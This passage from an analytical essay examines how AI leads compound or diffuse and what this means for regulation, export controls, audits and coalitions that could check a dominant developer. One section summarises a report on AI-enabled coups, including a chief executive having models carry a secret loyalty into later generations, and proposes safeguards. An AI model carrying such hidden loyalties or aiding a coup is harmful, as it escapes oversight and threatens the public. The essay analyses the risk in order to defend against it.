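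Separate rules could deal with the two dangers. Companies near the frontier would have to accept evaluators and waiting periods. Anyone developing a model above a modest level of ability would have to test whether the model gives serious help with mass-casualty weapons. If the government ran those tests for free, a start-up or university would lose some time but little money. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights might need to pass a stricter test, since it could not correct a mistake after release.

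Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, than require official approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). The European Union's new strict liability rules apply from 9 December 2026. Liability spares small firms the cost of an approval process and lets developers decide how to make their products safe. But it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but a start-up worth $50 million can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $50,000. Compulsory insurance would close part of this gap, though insurers might refuse to cover such a loss or charge more than a small developer could afford.

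Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls on chips while it seeks a safety agreement with China. These controls may be the part of his plan most likely to favour the large American companies. Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, so controls that slow those companies also weaken the main alternative to the closed American services. Amodei defends the controls by arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who shares that fear may accept the loss of competition, but size thresholds that exempt American start-ups from audits would not restore it.

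## When smaller actors keep up and when the leader pulls away

The American government uses export controls to keep Chinese developers behind. Whether followers like these catch up or fall further back depends on how fast a lead compounds and how fast the leader's technology spreads to others.

### Buterin's growth argument

In his essay *Balance of power*, Vitalik Buterin considers an actor with twice the resources of another. If progress is proportional to resources, the ratio between them stays at two. If twice the resources yield more than twice the progress, the ratio rises slightly above two by the next year and keeps growing without limit.

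Suppose one company has $20 billion and grows by 50% a year, while another has $10 billion and grows by 40%. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 2.14 after one year and to about 4 after ten. In Buterin's argument, the ratio would rise faster, because a wider lead also widens the gap in growth rates.

Buterin thinks two forces have usually kept the leader from pulling away. Large organisations are inefficient, because departments pursue their own interests and managers have little first-hand knowledge of the work. Technology and know-how also spread, so followers get some of the leader's progress without paying for it.

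Automation weakens the first force. A company that replaces 50,000 employees with AI no longer has to coordinate that many people, each with their own career and opinions. Rose Hadshar says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that organisations tend to stop growing once more workers no longer make them more effective, and that even a billionaire cannot easily find people who have the right skills and are willing to do the work. The owner of an AI workforce can copy it as fast as the supply of computers allows, and so can turn money into labour, and labour into more money, much faster than is possible today.

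Products that people can use but not inspect weaken the second force. An AI developer that buys access to a competitor's closed model sees only its answers. It can learn something from them, which is why developers try to prevent distillation, but it can't see how the competitor trained the model.

The diminishing returns in scaling laws don't necessarily contradict Buterin, because revenue funds next year's training and may not closely follow accuracy. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, doubling the compute reduces a model's prediction error by only 3.4%. Twice the compute could still bring in more than twice the revenue if customers pay much more for a slightly better model, but it probably won't if they are content with the second-best model.

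### A simple model of leads

One equation can combine the two forces. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, and nobody has measured the rates it uses. Let D be the natural logarithm of the leader's resources divided by the follower's, so that D is zero when they are equal. Let s be the yearly advantage from size and d the rate of diffusion. D then changes at a yearly rate of:

(s − d)D

After t years, D equals its starting value multiplied by e^((s − d)t). A twofold lead means that D starts at ln 2, or about 0.69. With s at 0.3, the ratio of the leader's resources to the follower's develops like this:

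| Years | d = 0.2 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 168 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Fairly small differences in diffusion determine whether actors stay nearly equal or one dominates. The lead grows whenever s is larger than d, however small it was at the start.

Faster progress does not by itself widen the lead. If s is 0.3 and d is 0.4, and AI doubles both, the follower catches up twice as quickly. If AI doubles only s, to 0.6, the twofold lead grows to 168-fold in ten years. AI therefore favours the leader if it speeds up the leader's research more than it speeds up the spread of the results.

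The model leaves out many possibilities, such as followers forming an alliance, a court breaking up the leader, or a war destroying the leader's data centres. It also leaves out limits on growth, such as the number of chips the world can make. And it keeps the rates fixed, although a leader with more to lose may share less.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence about s comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studied internal data on its models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

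METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

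The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. One possible explanation is that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. METR gives two others, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The redactions are also an example of a leader deliberately slowing diffusion, which lowers d.

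Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing. If methods supplied a share m of the earlier progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of:

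1 + 1/m

The figure is 3 if methods accounted for half of the progress and 2.5 if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress in methods depends on the square root of their product. Without extra computing, a company needs 2² = 4 times the labour to double that progress and 3² = 9 times to triple it. Researchers also make the easy discoveries first, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10. Anthropic employees have informally reported a figure of about 12.

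Other evidence suggests a smaller gain. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days of work for each day of work by its human researchers. If an agent's day of work were worth as much as a person's, the agents would quadruple OpenAI's research labour.

OpenAI's agents are also much better at some tasks than others. In October 2026, working without human help, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which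 tasks they give to agents.

In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents multiply each person's labour by about 1.7. If labour and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, the answer about compute implies a factor of only 1.4.

The survey question was hypothetical, and some researchers may have compared the newest agents with slightly older ones rather than with none. Still, with estimates ranging from 1.4 to 12, it is hard to tell how much advantage a leader gets from its own AI.

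### Why the gains might fade or spread

AI can speed up research without starting an endless chain of improvements. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the feedback from one improvement to the next would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

In a simplified version of this argument, each improvement in a model leads to a further improvement r times as large. An initial gain of 10% then adds up to:

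10% / (1 − r)

If the feedback is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and an initial gain of 10% grows to only 11% to 12.5% in total. If r reaches 1, the gains continue indefinitely.

One of Naam's arguments in September, before METR's assessment, was that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's estimate counts against this, at least for Anthropic, but does not settle whether the acceleration can sustain itself. As Lorica notes, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

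In a later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data from inside companies. Extrapolations from benchmarks suggested that models could complete tasks 33 times as long as those they reliably completed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those they reliably completed at Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress will be slower than the growth in code and experiments because of other bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

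The gains can also spread, because followers can use AI for research too. Suppose AI doubles the leader's pace and an older open model raises a follower's pace by half. Each year the leader makes 24 months of progress at the old pace and the follower makes 18, so the follower falls another six months behind. If the follower could use the leader's best model, both would make 24 months of progress and the gap would stop growing. But the leader might sell access to that model and forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

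### Models that outsiders cannot use

A company can use a new model for months before anyone else. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). People who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had changed little apart from one sudden jump.

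Releasing a model does not give everyone equal use of it either. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers do.

The importance of a delay depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, someone who is L months behind trails by a factor of:

g^(L/12)

Anton Korinek estimated tenfold growth a year. Doubling the pace of progress would square that factor, to a hundredfold:

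| Lag | Gap at tenfold growth | Gap at hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 10 | 100 |

If the leader uses its model privately for three months before releasing it, an open model that is three months behind the best public model is six months behind the leader. At the faster pace, a six-month lag is a tenfold gap.

A developer may have good reasons to delay a release, such as testing whether the model helps people make weapons. But the delay also extends the company's lead if its own researchers keep using the model. The waiting period that Dario Amodei proposed for a company's own use of new models would reduce this side effect.

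### How long leads have lasted

Followers have usually caught up with the leading public model within about a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in a well-known public ranking in March 2024. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. 130 days later, DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1.

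A lead can also open suddenly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses benchmark scores to estimate that the length of task the models could complete half the time rose from about 12 hours to 87 in that period. Naam's comparison with data from inside companies gives reason to doubt that real work improved as much. If the jump came mainly from a larger training run, competitors could repeat it once they had enough chips.

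Revenue has not always favoured the larger company. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. At tenfold and 3.5-fold growth, a company with a tenth of its competitor's revenue would catch up after this many years:

ln(10) / ln(10/3.5) ≈ 2.2

The simple model can't explain this kind of overtaking, because in it the gap can shrink towards zero but never reverse. A follower that makes better choices can beat a richer rival, and Anthropic could then spend its extra revenue on compute.

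However, Anthropic already had money from Amazon and Google. The lead has moved among a small group of well-funded companies, and no university or volunteer network has joined them. These companies' compute differed less than threefold at the end of 2025. By comparison, training GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B.

Diffusion probably works differently inside and outside this group. Frontier companies can hire each other's researchers and have the chips to test what they learn. A small developer may learn the same method but be unable to afford the experiments. So d may be larger than s among the leading companies, but smaller than s between those companies and everyone else. The leaders would then stay close to one another while outsiders fell further behind.

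### Which restraints survive a large lead

In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a person with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems, design weapons and persuade people to cooperate. Auditors, judges, competing companies and others who would normally discover or resist the plot would have only weaker systems to help them.

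A large lead would also make secret loyalties more dangerous. In her interview, Hadshar describes how a chief executive might tell a company's AI to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then pass it on to the generation after. A company that far ahead would probably be one of the government's few suppliers, so the loyalty could end up in military systems.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several safeguards:

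- Developers should train their models to refuse to help with coups, and let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties.
- Companies should protect their systems against tampering and monitor how their own staff use the most powerful models.
- Developers should disclose what their systems can do and give several independent bodies access to powerful capabilities.
- Governments should set clear rules for their own use of AI and buy it from more than one supplier.

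Some of these safeguards become harder to maintain as the lead grows. An army loses little by dividing its orders among three suppliers whose models are similar. But if one supplier's model can do ten times as much as the others, relying partly on the other two would leave the army with a much weaker defence, and officers will press for exceptions. The table compares dividing orders with other restraints.

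| Restraint | When competitors are close | When the leader is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who can leave | Strong | Weak for anyone who needs the best model |
| Several suppliers to the government | Costs little | Costs a lot of capability |
| Outside auditors | Can use similar AI to examine the leader's | May have to rely on the leader's own AI |
| Courts and regulators | Effective if officials enforce their orders | Effective only while the leader still needs people who obey the law |
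| Makers of chips | Can refuse to sell more | Can still refuse, but cannot take back chips already installed |
| Employees who refuse to help | Hard to replace | Strong only until AI can do their work |

Audits already depend on the company's cooperation, even with competitors close behind. METR was not paid, but Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

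Even so, METR disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A legal right of access would let evaluators disagree publicly without risking their next invitation.

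Access matters most before the lead becomes large. Some people would accept a temporary concentration of power in a company or government they trust if it promised to share that power later. The essay on Windows on Theory objects that centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future, just as violent revolutions have often ended in authoritarian rule. Other actors can enforce that promise while the leader still needs their money, labour or chips, but later they may have to rely on its goodwill.

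### Whether smaller holders could match a leader together

Followers can offset a lead by combining their resources. If the followers have equal resources, the number needed to match the leader is the leader's resources divided by one follower's. Two followers can match a leader that has twice the resources of each, but if they lose 30% of their combined resources to poor coordination, it takes three.

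In the earlier example with d at 0.2, the lead grows to 6.6-fold after ten years, and it takes ten followers with the same loss to match it. After twenty years, it takes 240. If followers wait, a large enough coalition may therefore become impossible to organise.

Frontier developers have similar enough amounts of compute that a coalition of smaller ones could, in theory, match a larger one. On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, Anthropic and SpaceX together had the equivalent of 1.81 million Nvidia H100 chips, slightly more than OpenAI's 1.74 million. Compute is much less evenly spread among countries. All countries outside the United States, including China, have together received about 28% of the world's AI compute since 2022. Even if they pooled it, they would have roughly as much as Google alone and less than half as much as the United States.

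A coalition of smaller actors would need more than chips to keep up with the leader. If the leader's unpublished methods get three times as much out of each chip, a coalition without them needs three times as many chips. Its members would have to share their own methods, practice problems for training and best models, which are the things companies guard most closely. A member could learn from the others and then leave. Someone would also have to decide what the shared model may do and who may use it, and that person or committee could become a new centre of power.

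A coalition that wants only to restrain the leader may need less than one that wants to keep up. It could finance independent auditors, defend its members' computers or agree not to buy from a company that refuses inspection. Small countries also hold some inputs that the largest companies need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make chips for Nvidia.

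If the governments of such countries acted together, they could make further sales depend on inspections or shared access, but they would lose income and might face retaliation from the United States. The threat to withhold sales would be strongest while the leader needed new chips every year to stay ahead, and much weaker if the leader could make large gains by improving its methods on the chips it already had.
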